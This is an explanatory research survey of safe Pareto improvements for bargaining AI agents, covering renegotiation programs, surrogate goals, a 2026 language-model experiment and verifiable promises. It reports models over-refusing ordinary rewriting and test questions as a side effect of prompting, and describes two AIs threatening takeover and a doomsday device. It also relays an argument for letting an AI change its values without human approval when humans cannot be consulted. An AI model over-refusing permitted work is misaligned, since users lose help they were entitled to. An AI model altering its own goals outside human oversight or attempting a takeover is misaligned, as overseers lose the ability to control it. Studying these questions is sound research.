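In the Scheduling Game with shared lotteries, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between the two. The worst of these is Slot 2 for owner 1 and Slot 1 for owner 2, and each owner gets 1 from their worst outcome. The PMM is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs the owners get from meeting in Slot 3.

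Suppose that two programs would otherwise end at some outcome a. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that player i can add every outcome a′ that satisfies two conditions:

uᵢ(a′) ≥ max(mᵢ, uᵢ(a)) and uⱼ(a′) = max(mⱼ, uⱼ(a)).

Player i gets at least its PMM payoff and at least what it would have got anyway. The other player's payoff rises to its PMM level if it was below that, and otherwise stays the same. These outcomes form player i's fallback set, which the paper calls its Pareto meet projection.

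Suppose both programs default to INSIST, and each originally accepts only its owner's favourite slot after a clash. These sets don't overlap, so both owners would get 0. AI 1's fallback set contains the outcomes that give owner 2 exactly 1 and owner 1 between 1 and 3. AI 2's contains those that give owner 1 exactly 1 and owner 2 between 1 and 3. If both programs add their fallback sets, the two sets overlap only where each owner gets 1, so the AIs meet in Slot 3. The owners don't have to agree beforehand that Slot 3 is a fair compromise.

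Adding more outcomes to the fallback set could harm an owner. Suppose owner 1 also accepted a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each owner on average. A program for AI 2 that would have accepted Slot 1 could now refuse it and hold out for the coin toss, raising owner 2's payoff from 1 to 2 and reducing owner 1's from 3 to 2. Without the coin toss, nothing in the fallback set gives owner 2 a similar reward for refusing Slot 1.

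### The guarantee and its assumptions

Theorem 3 of the paper states that both players can get at least their PMM payoffs from programs that are individually optimal given their beliefs. It relies on these assumptions:

- The owners commit simultaneously and independently. As Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), explain, neither owner treats its own choice as useful evidence about the other's.
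- All commitments are credible. Each program can read the other's code exactly, check whether it follows the required template, and determine how it would respond to different programs. All programs halt.
- Both owners have complete information, so each knows the available strategies and what every outcome is worth to both. (Private information requires additional methods.)
- The possible outcomes form a continuous range, for example through shared lotteries, so that the fallback sets are never empty.
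- Both programs use the same selection rule. If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one the rule would have picked, the new choice must also be at least as good for both.
- Each owner maximises its expected payoff according to its beliefs, which may be wrong. Between equally good programs, it chooses the one that accepts more outcomes.
- Each owner is certain that nobody will punish it for offering to renegotiate. Programs that never renegotiate treat its program just as they would treat its default. Programs that do renegotiate respond to its fallback set, if at all, only by accepting some of the outcomes in it.

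Suppose each owner has chosen a program that is optimal given its beliefs, but at least one owner would get less than its PMM payoff. Under these assumptions, adding a fallback set to each program keeps both programs optimal and gives both owners at least their PMM payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for any number of players.

The proof considers what happens when owner 1 adds a fallback set, taking each program that AI 2 might have in turn:

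1. If AI 2's program accepts nothing in the fallback set, the overlap doesn't change, so neither does the outcome.
2. If the two programs would have reached agreement anyway, the overlap gains only outcomes that are at least as good for both owners. The condition on the selection rule ensures that the new choice is also at least as good for both.
3. If they would not have reached agreement, they now choose something from the fallback set, which is at least as good for both as the original outcome.

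Owner 1 therefore never loses by adding the fallback set, whatever it believes about AI 2's program, and the same argument applies to owner 2. When both add their fallback sets, the sets always share an outcome that gives each owner at least its PMM payoff, so neither can end up with less.

The proof shows only that adding a fallback set is never worse for an owner, so the theorem needs a rule for ties. Adding the set is strictly better if the owner thinks their program might clash with one that accepts the fallback. In the Scheduling Game, the fallback would raise the owner's payoff in such a clash from 0 to at least 1.

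Earlier results required players to know more about each other. Rabin, who introduced the PMM in work on communication before a game, showed that players are guaranteed at least their PMM payoffs if they know each other's strategies exactly, but not if they may be mistaken about them. Theorem 3 allows mistaken beliefs, because the programs can adjust to each other after the owners have submitted them. Macé and colleagues also relate the PMM to proposals by Yudkowsky and Armstrong for AIs with different ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky described a joint procedure that gives everyone at least the PMM if all use it, but he didn't prove that each would choose to.

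### Why the programs may stop there

Meeting in Slot 3 is still inefficient, since a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 would give each owner 2 on average. The programs may fail to reach this better outcome because each owner hopes the other will concede.

Suppose owner 1 is certain that AI 2's program will accept any outcome that gives owner 2 at least 1.1. Efficient outcomes in this game give the owners 4 in total, so owner 1 expects to get 2.9 by offering owner 2 at most 1.1. If owner 2 has the matching belief about AI 1's program, owner 2 will offer owner 1 at most 1.1. The best outcome that both programs accept then gives each owner 1.1. Both owners acted optimally given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong.

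DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if no two players can get their best payoffs at the same time, beliefs consistent with their assumptions can leave players arbitrarily close to the PMM. Their assumptions therefore can't guarantee any fixed amount above it. Further rounds of renegotiation don't solve the problem, even if both sides must gain something in each round, because an owner who expects the other owner to concede almost everything by the last round will make only a tiny concession each time.

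### How much the guarantee is worth

Macé and colleagues explain the guarantee with an example that has the same payoffs as the 100-unit game. Two nations, Aliceland and Bobbesia, divide a territory worth 100, and each loses 50 if they go to war. Each nation chooses a bargaining strategy and, separately, a less harmful outcome that replaces war if both name the same one. The replacement matters only if the talks fail, and it then leaves both nations better off than war would.

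The efficient outcomes in the 100-unit game range from 100–0 to 0–100, so each AI's worst efficient payoff is 0. With the guarantee, each AI gets at least 0 instead of −50. But the AIs may still waste all 100 units, for example by walking away and leaving the resource unused, when an even split would have given each of them 50.

The size of the benefit depends on how conflict compares with giving the other side everything it wants:

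| Game | Payoffs in conflict | Guaranteed payoffs | An even, efficient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 60-or-40 game | −50, −50 | 40, 40 | 50, 50 |
| 100-unit game | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| 100-unit game in which conflict leaves both with nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

In the Scheduling and 60-or-40 games, the even outcomes require a shared coin toss. The guarantee is most valuable when conflict is very harmful and the efficient outcomes are not too lopsided. If the AIs can demand only 60 or 40, the less favourable efficient outcome is still worth 40. But if conflict is no worse for either side than full concession, the guarantee adds nothing, as the last row shows.

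The guarantee can also help one side much more than the other. In the earlier variant, where the second AI could use at most 50 units and conflict left both with nothing, efficient outcomes gave the first AI between 50 and 100 and the second between 0 and 50. The PMM is therefore (50, 0). If the AIs clashed over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, the guarantee would give the first AI at least 50 but might leave the second with nothing.

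Macé and colleagues emphasise extreme cases such as mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out annihilation. That would be a large benefit even if they never reached a fair deal.

### Finnveden's objection

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that nobody will punish an offer to renegotiate. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the fallback set, as DiGiovanni and colleagues define it, is available to any program that uses conditional set-valued renegotiation, however aggressively it bargains. The other side therefore has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively.

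This could happen in the Scheduling Game. Suppose AI 1's default is INSIST and its program accepts only Slot 1 after a clash. Owner 2 gets 1 if AI 2's program accepts Slot 1 and 0 if it refuses. If owner 1 then adds the fallback set, owner 2 gets 1 even when AI 2's program refuses Slot 1, as long as it accepts Slot 3.

| | AI 2 accepts Slot 1 | AI 2 refuses Slot 1 but accepts Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|
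| **AI 1 offers no fallback** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **AI 1 offers the fallback set** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

Owner 1 can't assume that offering a fallback is safe, because with the fallback, owner 2 no longer loses a payoff of 1 by refusing Slot 1. If AI 2's program refuses because of the fallback set, owner 1's payoff falls from 3 to 1. Refusing would even be better for owner 2 if it had any chance of leading AI 1's program to accept something more favourable to owner 2.

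*Update for readers*, one author's note attached to the post by Macé and colleagues, calls the original argument "pretty questionable" for this reason. The proposed fix is for AI 1's program to add its fallback set only if AI 2's program doesn't respond by becoming more restrictive. In the example, if AI 2's program accepted Slot 1 when there was no fallback but refused it when there was one, it would lose the fallback and get 0, so it would have no reason to refuse.

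The author was "not very confident" that the fix works but thought it promising. The fix requires AI 1's program to predict how AI 2's program would respond to two versions of AI 1's code, while AI 2's program may be making similar predictions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes the conditional offer as apparently straightforward but still in need of formal confirmation. It lists reworking the program as a research goal, and no corrected version of the theorem appears to have been published. The original post called the assumptions about beliefs "mild" until a July 2026 revision changed this to "arguably strong".

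The agenda raises another objection, credited to Finnveden and James Faville. An AI might avoid basing its demands on detailed information about the other side, because others could exploit that. Instead, it might consider only something simple, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. If it opts out of SPIs itself, it might bargain harder against anyone who uses them. A conditional fallback wouldn't prevent this, because an AI that opts out isn't relying on the fallback.

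### When a safer failure encourages higher demands

Even if programs never punish renegotiation, owners may choose more aggressive defaults because they expect renegotiation to reduce the damage from any clash. The agenda compares this to moral hazard, where people take more risks because someone else will bear part of the loss.

In the Scheduling Game, INSIST was better than giving way only when the probability q that the other side would yield was above one third. Suppose both sides now use renegotiation programs that turn a clash into a meeting in Slot 3, and that YIELD recognises INSIST inside these programs. Insisting is then worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, while always giving way is still worth 1. Insisting is therefore better whenever the other side has any chance of yielding.

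The earlier game of locking in or waiting shows how much this could matter. When the demand was 90 and conflict cost each AI 50, each locked in 40% of the time and averaged 34. Suppose renegotiation raises the payoff from conflict to 0. If the AIs don't change how often they lock in, they still clash 16% of the time, but their average rises to 42. If they take the safer fallback into account, the equilibrium condition becomes

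90(1 − p) = 10p + 50(1 − p),

so p is 80%. The AIs then clash 64% of the time, and their average falls to 18. Each clash does less harm, but there are so many more clashes that both AIs end up worse off than they were without renegotiation.

An SPI rules out such losses only for a given set of original strategies. The agenda therefore considers what other conditions an AI's bargaining strategy would need to meet before others would agree to an SPI with it. One is participation independence, which means that the AI makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. Renegotiation programs meet this condition when owners commit simultaneously, because each owner chooses its default without seeing the other's choice and the program keeps the demands in that default.

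A stronger condition, foreknowledge independence, requires an AI to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not renegotiate. An AI that locks in 80% of the time because it expects a safer fallback can satisfy participation independence, since it locks in at that rate whether or not the other side renegotiates. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have locked in only 40% of the time had it known there would be no fallback. Researchers have not settled whether AIs need to satisfy foreknowledge independence, or exactly how to define it.

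### A doomsday device and commitments made in sequence

Renegotiation can also make a conflict less destructive without ending it. In an example from the agenda, two AIs, A and B, are negotiating over which values to give a successor system, and each will attempt to take over if they can't agree. They simultaneously submit programs to a central server. A's program demands a 50% share for A's values whatever happens. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B's program triggers the device.

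In the renegotiation version, both programs keep their demands but add a proposal that, if the other side refuses, each side may attempt a takeover but neither will use a doomsday device. The proposals match, so the AIs still fight, but without the device. Against a program that doesn't renegotiate, B's program keeps its original threat, demanding 80% and triggering the device if refused.

This example also assumes that neither AI commits first, but the order could matter. If owner 1 can publish INSIST before owner 2 chooses a program, owner 2 does best to accept Slot 1, so owner 1 gets 3. If owner 1 instead publishes a program that insists but offers Slot 3 after a clash, owner 2 can refuse Slot 1 and still get 1, and owner 1 might also get only 1. An owner who expects to move first therefore has a reason to leave out the fallback.

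A conditional fallback might change these incentives, but nobody has published a proof that it does. The agenda reports unpublished work in which the main argument for the guarantee doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment. It says this needs more careful checking, since an AI might influence another's choice by announcing its own commitment first. Macé and colleagues also mention unpublished work on games played in sequence, where they argue that, under stronger assumptions about beliefs, players would choose to renegotiate with others whose original demands don't depend on whether the other side is willing to renegotiate.

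The answer affects when AIs should commit to SPIs. If a second mover can't give the first mover enough reason to renegotiate, an AI that waits too long could lose the chance to use an SPI. But AIs that hurry to commit might adopt crude demands that leave no room for renegotiation, which the agenda treats as a separate risk.

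## The Demand Game and surrogate goals: making failed bargaining less costly

Renegotiation programs deal with a clash after it has happened. An older proposal changes the delegates' instructions before they start to bargain, so that a clash does less harm if it comes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced SPIs with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. (Macé and colleagues later borrowed the countries for an example with different payoffs.)

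### Two countries and a desert

Both countries want to annex a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or not. Two armed demands lead to a devastating war, and a country with an army can invade one without. If neither has an army, nobody fights, even if both send their leaders to demand the desert. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell:

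| | Bobbesia demands with an army | Bobbesia refrains with an army | Bobbesia demands without an army | Bobbesia refrains without an army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands with an army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland refrains with an army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland demands without an army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains without an army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

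Each parliament leaves the decision to its own expert commission, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. By default, each parliament tells its commission to demand whatever the commission thinks is best for the country. The instructions are public and binding, so one country's instruction can depend on the other's, as in a program game.

Whatever the other country does, a country does better with either armed option than with either unarmed one, so the commissions will raise armies. The remaining game is a version of Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with a probability of one quarter, so war breaks out about 6% of the time and each country's average payoff is 0.75. But the commissions may not play that equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments are unable or unwilling to estimate how likely each outcome is, so they can't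 simply agree on a compromise that beats their expected average.

### New instructions for the delegates

The parliaments can still gain by changing both commissions' instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and each must treat two unarmed demands, which would really give each country 1, as if they were a war worth −3. A parliament could enforce this by paying its commissioners according to a new table:

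| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both countries then do at least as well as before, for the following reasons:

1. Under the original instructions, the commissions choose only between demanding and refraining with an army, because the unarmed options always pay less.
2. Those two choices have exactly the payoffs in the new table, so the new game differs from the old one only in its labels.
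3. The commissions should therefore make the same choices in both games. If Aliceland's commission would have demanded the desert with an army, it now demands it without one.
4. The countries' real payoffs stay the same in every case except a clash, which now gives each country 1 instead of −3.

| What the commissions would have done with armies | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies |
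|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average would rise from 0.75 to 1, but the argument doesn't rely on that estimate.

The false value of −3 is essential. If the parliaments only banned armies, each commission would do better by demanding the desert than by refraining, whatever the other did. Both would demand it and each country would get 1, which is worse for a country whose commission would otherwise have won the desert and got 2. With the false value, the commissions fear a clash as much as before, so neither country loses bargaining power.

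Each instruction must also take effect only if the other country gives the matching one. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send its army and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the countries can carry out an SPI through a program equilibrium, using conditional instructions much like the program COPY.

### Assumptions about the delegates

Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the altered one, and Π(Γ) the outcome that the delegates reach when they play Γ. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

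u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u gives the real payoffs of the principals, the parties for whom the delegates act, and the inequality holds for each of them. Because nobody knows what the delegates will do in either game, the proof needs assumptions about how their play in one relates to their play in the other.

One assumption is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The other is that they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if there is a relabelling Φ of the actions such that, for every player i and outcome a,

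uᵢ(a) = λᵢu′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ, with λᵢ > 0.

This allows payoffs to differ in scale and starting point, neither of which affects a player's incentives. In the desert example, λᵢ is 1 and cᵢ is 0.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call both assumptions very weak, but the one about isomorphic games is open to doubt. As Schelling argued, details that don't affect the payoffs can draw players towards one equilibrium. Commissions, for example, might expect more firmness from an army at the border than from a visiting leader. The theory also assumes that the delegates have no interests of their own, and that they can't make further commitments, which leaves commitment races out of their game.

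Finding an SPI can be hard in larger games. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists under these assumptions is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem and its proof, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. If the principals can create new options for their delegates and attach any achievable payoffs to them, a computer can find an SPI in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

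A game may have several SPIs, which raises the SPI selection problem again. Suppose a treaty could replace war with any outcome in which neither country has an army. Aliceland would prefer the outcome in which it gets the desert, worth 2 to it and 0 to Bobbesia, while Bobbesia would prefer the reverse. Each country has less at stake than in the original dispute, because even its less favoured replacement is 3 better than war. But if they can't agree on a replacement, the risk of war remains. The fallback sets in renegotiation programs partly address this problem.

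### When only one side changes its delegate

Sometimes one principal can bring about an SPI alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two owners who each deploy a robot. The robots can work on either of two projects and do best if they choose the same one, but each owner prefers a different project. They also share a resource, which Robot 1 is tempted to steal and Robot 2 guards, and the guarding wastes effort on both sides.

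If Owner 1 commits Robot 1 not to steal, Robot 2 can stop guarding and both owners gain, whichever projects the robots choose:

| Projects chosen | Real payoffs with stealing and guarding | Real payoffs without | Value Robot 1 must assign to its owner's new payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Project 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| Robot 1 chooses Project 1, Robot 2 chooses Project 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
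| Robot 1 chooses Project 2, Robot 2 chooses Project 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Both choose Project 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |

The last column prevents the change from affecting the choice of project. With the real payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 3, Robot 1 could never do worse by choosing Project 1. That might push both robots towards Project 1, and Owner 2 would then get 3 instead of a possible 4. Owner 1 therefore has Robot 1 value the outcomes as it did before, and Owner 2 changes nothing.

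### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. It is a goal added to an AI so that others threaten that goal instead of what the AI's principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In that post, the added goal is deliberately meaningless, such as preventing anyone from making a particular sphere.

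*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend 100 dollars on adverts attacking his business. If Bob has instructed his agent beforehand to care as much about Alice burning 100 dollars of her own money as about her spending it on the adverts, she can threaten to burn the money instead. Her threat is as effective as before, but Bob loses nothing if she carries it out.

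To see who gains, suppose that leaving the market costs Bob $300 and earns Alice $200, that the adverts would cost him $1,000, and that his agent gives in 70% of the time. Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses.

| | Alice threatens adverts | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent gives in | 70% | 70% |
| Alice's average | 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = 110 | 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = 110 |
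| Bob's average | −0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −510 | −0.7 × 300 = −210 |

Bob's average loss falls by 300 dollars and Alice loses nothing. Bob is no better at resisting threats, since he still leaves the market 70% of the time. But he doesn't need to work out how often Alice would make a threat or how often his agent should refuse. A commitment never to give in would depend on those judgements and would take away Alice's gains.

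The agent must respond to both threats the same way. If it reasoned that burning money is harmless and gave in only 20% of the time, Alice would lose 40 dollars on average by making that threat, so she would go back to threatening adverts.

When the agent treats both threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could have his agent give in slightly less often to threats of adverts, but this might hurt him if Alice never learned about the surrogate goal. He could also make the harmless threat cheaper for her to carry out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda suggests that such a discount can compensate a threatener who doubts that the agent will give in. For example, if Alice thought the agent would give in to money-burning threats only 68% of the time, threatening to burn 100 dollars would earn her 104 on average. If threatening to burn 81 dollars had the same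 effect on the agent, her average would return to 110.

Alice might also threaten the original and surrogate goals at once to increase the pressure on the agent. Baumann's post recommends choosing a surrogate goal unrelated to the original one, so that no single act threatens both. For example, a surrogate goal of preventing murder wouldn't help a person who wants to survive, because a death threat would target both goals. Even with an unrelated goal, a threatener can still combine two separate threats. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side usually knows exactly how the two threats compare for the other. The agent then has to weigh how reliably it deflects threats against how much it weakens its own bargaining position.

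This works only if Alice believes that the agent has the surrogate goal, and readable code could help her verify that. The Center's agenda suggests that a surrogate goal may be easier to verify than a renegotiation program. Alice would need to check only that Bob had changed the agent's goals and then left the bargaining to it, not how the agent would have responded to other programs. That may still be difficult if the goals are somewhere in the weights of a neural network.

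### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published what they believe is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They tested whether agents based on language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. Depending on the version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant or to burn the money that spreading them would have cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the same amount on baking pineapple pizzas.

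In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, so a surrogate goal would have made no difference. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Before the tests, the researchers therefore rewrote the basic prompt to make responses to real threats more varied and to discourage models from giving in to pointless ones.

They then compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
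- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on example responses, so that it would answer a surrogate threat as it answered the ordinary one. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** Ordinary code called the model three times. The first call detected whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, the second rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and the third responded to the result. The third call received no mention of surrogate goals.
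- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator.** This was the same, except that the researchers trained a model specially for the rewriting step.

The main measure was the squared difference between the probability that the original model would give in to the ordinary threat and the probability that the altered model would give in to the surrogate one. The researchers estimated each probability from 20 responses per scenario. A squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

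Fine-tuning came closest to matching the original behaviour, with three-step scaffolding a close second, and prompting was much worse. The order was the same for all the models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its scaffolding results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning on a model's own responses worked better than fine-tuning on those from the more capable GPT-4.

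An agent with a surrogate goal should not start protecting money from fire in everyday life. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat:

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with step-by-step reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
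| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompting, without step-by-step reasoning | More than 10 points |

Prompting also had side effects on unrelated tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on some standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores stayed about the same, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on test scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour three-step scaffolding overall, because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged whenever the detection step finds no surrogate threat.

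These results show that a language model can imitate its own responses to ordinary threats fairly accurately when it can only give in or refuse. The models date from 2023 and 2024. No threatener took part, so the experiment can't show whether one would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat. A threatener may find scaffolding more convincing than fine-tuning, because it could read the code that links the three calls more easily than it could interpret fine-tuned weights. Real disputes also offer more options than giving in or refusing. For example, Bob's agent might be able to answer hostile adverts by running positive ones, and it isn't obvious what the matching response to burned money would be.

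### Promises that outsiders can check afterwards

The original SPIs require each side to trust that the other's delegate has its new goals. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that such trust seems impossible when people or governments make the decisions themselves. They study promises that anyone can check by watching what the players do, so that courts or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce them.

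One such promise is to avoid certain actions. Suppose Alice, a contract lawyer, is negotiating with Bob. She would normally hide loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract that suits neither of them well. If she credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, her promise raises both players' payoffs by 1 for every combination of demands.

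A more elaborate promise uses a token game, in which the players' moves affect what follows only through a prior agreement. Suppose two countries dispute part of a seaway, and each can claim it with a navy or by diplomatic announcement. Before acting, each writes its choice on paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have already promised to carry out a particular lottery for each combination of choices. Some lotteries include claims to the whole seaway, which neither country would otherwise risk because a country that made such a claim alone would provoke international outrage.

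| Choices on paper | Payoffs if the countries had acted directly | Average payoffs from the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. The token game is therefore isomorphic to the original, so the countries should play it the same way and never end up worse off.

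But each country still loses 4 in a clash, because the lottery for two navies includes a 50% chance of a real naval conflict. The countries play the token game themselves, with their real preferences, so a harmless clash would encourage them to choose their navies more often. Aliceland and Bobbesia could make a clash harmless only because their delegates believed, or acted as if they believed, it was as bad as a war.

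This restriction rules out token games for the 100-unit game. An efficient outcome must keep its old payoffs, since any change would make one side worse off. If a player's new payoff is m times the old one plus b, keeping the payoffs of the 60–40 and 40–60 splits requires 60m + b = 60 and 40m + b = 40. The only solution is m = 1 and b = 0, so the conflict payoff must stay at −50. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove more generally that a two-player game with two or more different efficient payoffs among its plausible outcomes has no SPI of this kind, unless a single new outcome is at least as good as every old one.

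They also consider players who can prove what they would have done by default. If all players can do this, they can agree to replace any wasteful outcome, and an SPI exists whenever rational play in the original game could lead to waste. The 100-unit game then has an SPI after all, because the AIs could replace conflict and leave every efficient split unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that proving one's default is a strong requirement. People might meet it by having announced that they planned to follow a forthcoming paper's advice. AIs could meet it by showing the code that would have made the demand, as renegotiation programs do.

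### Better than which alternative?

An SPI improves on a particular set of strategies, but a principal might have other strategies available. The case for SPIs lacks an argument for choosing them over these alternatives. Oesterheld calls this a gap in their theoretical justification, and others call it the "justification gap".

In the desert example, both countries do better under the new instructions than under default delegation, which leaves the original game to the commissions. But Aliceland could instead publish a binding order to demand the desert with an army. If Bobbesia's commission read the order in time and could still adapt, its best reply would be to refrain. Aliceland would then get 2, compared with an average of 1 in the symmetric equilibrium under the new instructions. The proof compares the new instructions only with default delegation, so it gives Aliceland no reason to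 prefer them to the order. Bobbesia might reason the same way, and if both countries published such orders, they would go to war.

One reply is to look for a change that improves on every strategy, including the aggressive ones. Renegotiation programs are meant to do this, since an owner can put any default inside them. Another reply, which Oesterheld calls decision factorisation, is for the principal to adopt the surrogate goal as a separate decision, before deciding whether to make other commitments. In the advert example, Bob would give his agent the surrogate goal before deciding whether to bind it to refuse all threats. The principal then doesn't have to compare the surrogate goal with every possible strategy, but this works only if the principal hasn't already made the other commitments.

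### Higher demands when conflict costs less

Like renegotiation, the new instructions can encourage higher demands by making a clash less harmful. The false value of −3 keeps the commissions cautious, but each parliament knows that a clash will actually give its country 1, so it has a reason to appoint a more aggressive commission. Bob has a similar reason to build an agent that refuses more often, because he no longer loses anything when it refuses.

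Participation independence and foreknowledge independence are meant to reassure the other side. The Center's agenda shows how they differ with the example of an AI that demands 60% whether or not the other side participates in the SPI, but would have demanded only 50% had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't. Suppose AI 1 behaves like this in the 100-unit game, AI 2 always demands 50, and the SPI would leave both at 0 instead of −50 after a clash. AI 2's payoffs then compare with those from two other policies as follows:

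| AI 1's policy | AI 2's payoff if it participates | AI 2's payoff if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Demands 60 if AI 2 participates and 50 if it refuses | 0 | 50 |
| Demands 60 either way, but would have demanded 50 had it expected a refusal | 0 | −50 |
| Demands 50 either way, as it would have if it had expected a refusal | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row violates participation independence, and AI 2 does better by refusing. The policy in the middle row satisfies that condition, so AI 2 does better by participating. But both AIs would have got 50 if AI 1 had never counted on the SPI, and they end up in a full conflict if AI 2 refuses or can't participate. Foreknowledge independence rules out this middle policy, and only the policy in the bottom row satisfies both conditions.

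A principal could violate foreknowledge independence without noticing. Oesterheld imagines planning to hand his resources over in 20 years to an AI with a surrogate goal. If expecting that protection changes many of his decisions in the meantime, such as how to train his AI systems, his bargaining position will already depend on it. Adopting the surrogate goal first would help, because an agent that really cares about it has something to lose when it sets its demands.

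### Commitments that come too early

These arrangements also work only if nobody has already ruled them out with a crude commitment. If Aliceland has irrevocably ordered its commission to demand the desert with an army, the two parliaments can't later agree to replace war with a meeting of leaders.

A sensible precaution can have the same effect. The Center's agenda describes developers who keep their AI under control by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. If a conflict between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't consult humans. The agenda argues that this exception would add very little risk of the AI pursuing the wrong goals.

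The Center expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without outside help, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. It plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It is cautious about training models to avoid such commitments, because a model that learned to put off commitments in general might also put off adopting an SPI.

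## Visible code and hidden facts: bargaining with private information

The guarantee for renegotiation programs assumes that each owner knows what every outcome is worth to the other. Readable code doesn't supply that knowledge, because a program can act on a fact that only its owner knows, such as how well the owner would do in a war:

```
def RESPOND(offer, owner):
    if offer >= owner.war_payoff:
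        return ACCEPT
    return FIGHT
```

Anyone can read this rule, but it depends on a number that the program receives as input when it runs. Game theorists call such a fact private information. They call each version of a player that the fact could imply, such as strong or weak, a type.

### Why rational parties fight

War is costly, so two rational parties should both prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two states that divide 100 dollars. Either can start a war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, and both do better with any split from 31–69 to 69–31.

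If both states feel certain of winning, each values war at 80 dollars and no split satisfies both. But Fearon argues that ignorance alone can't explain a war, since the states could tell each other what they know. They don't because each also wants a good deal, and so has a reason to exaggerate. A weak state would claim to be strong if that led the other side to demand less, so the other side has no reason to believe the claim.

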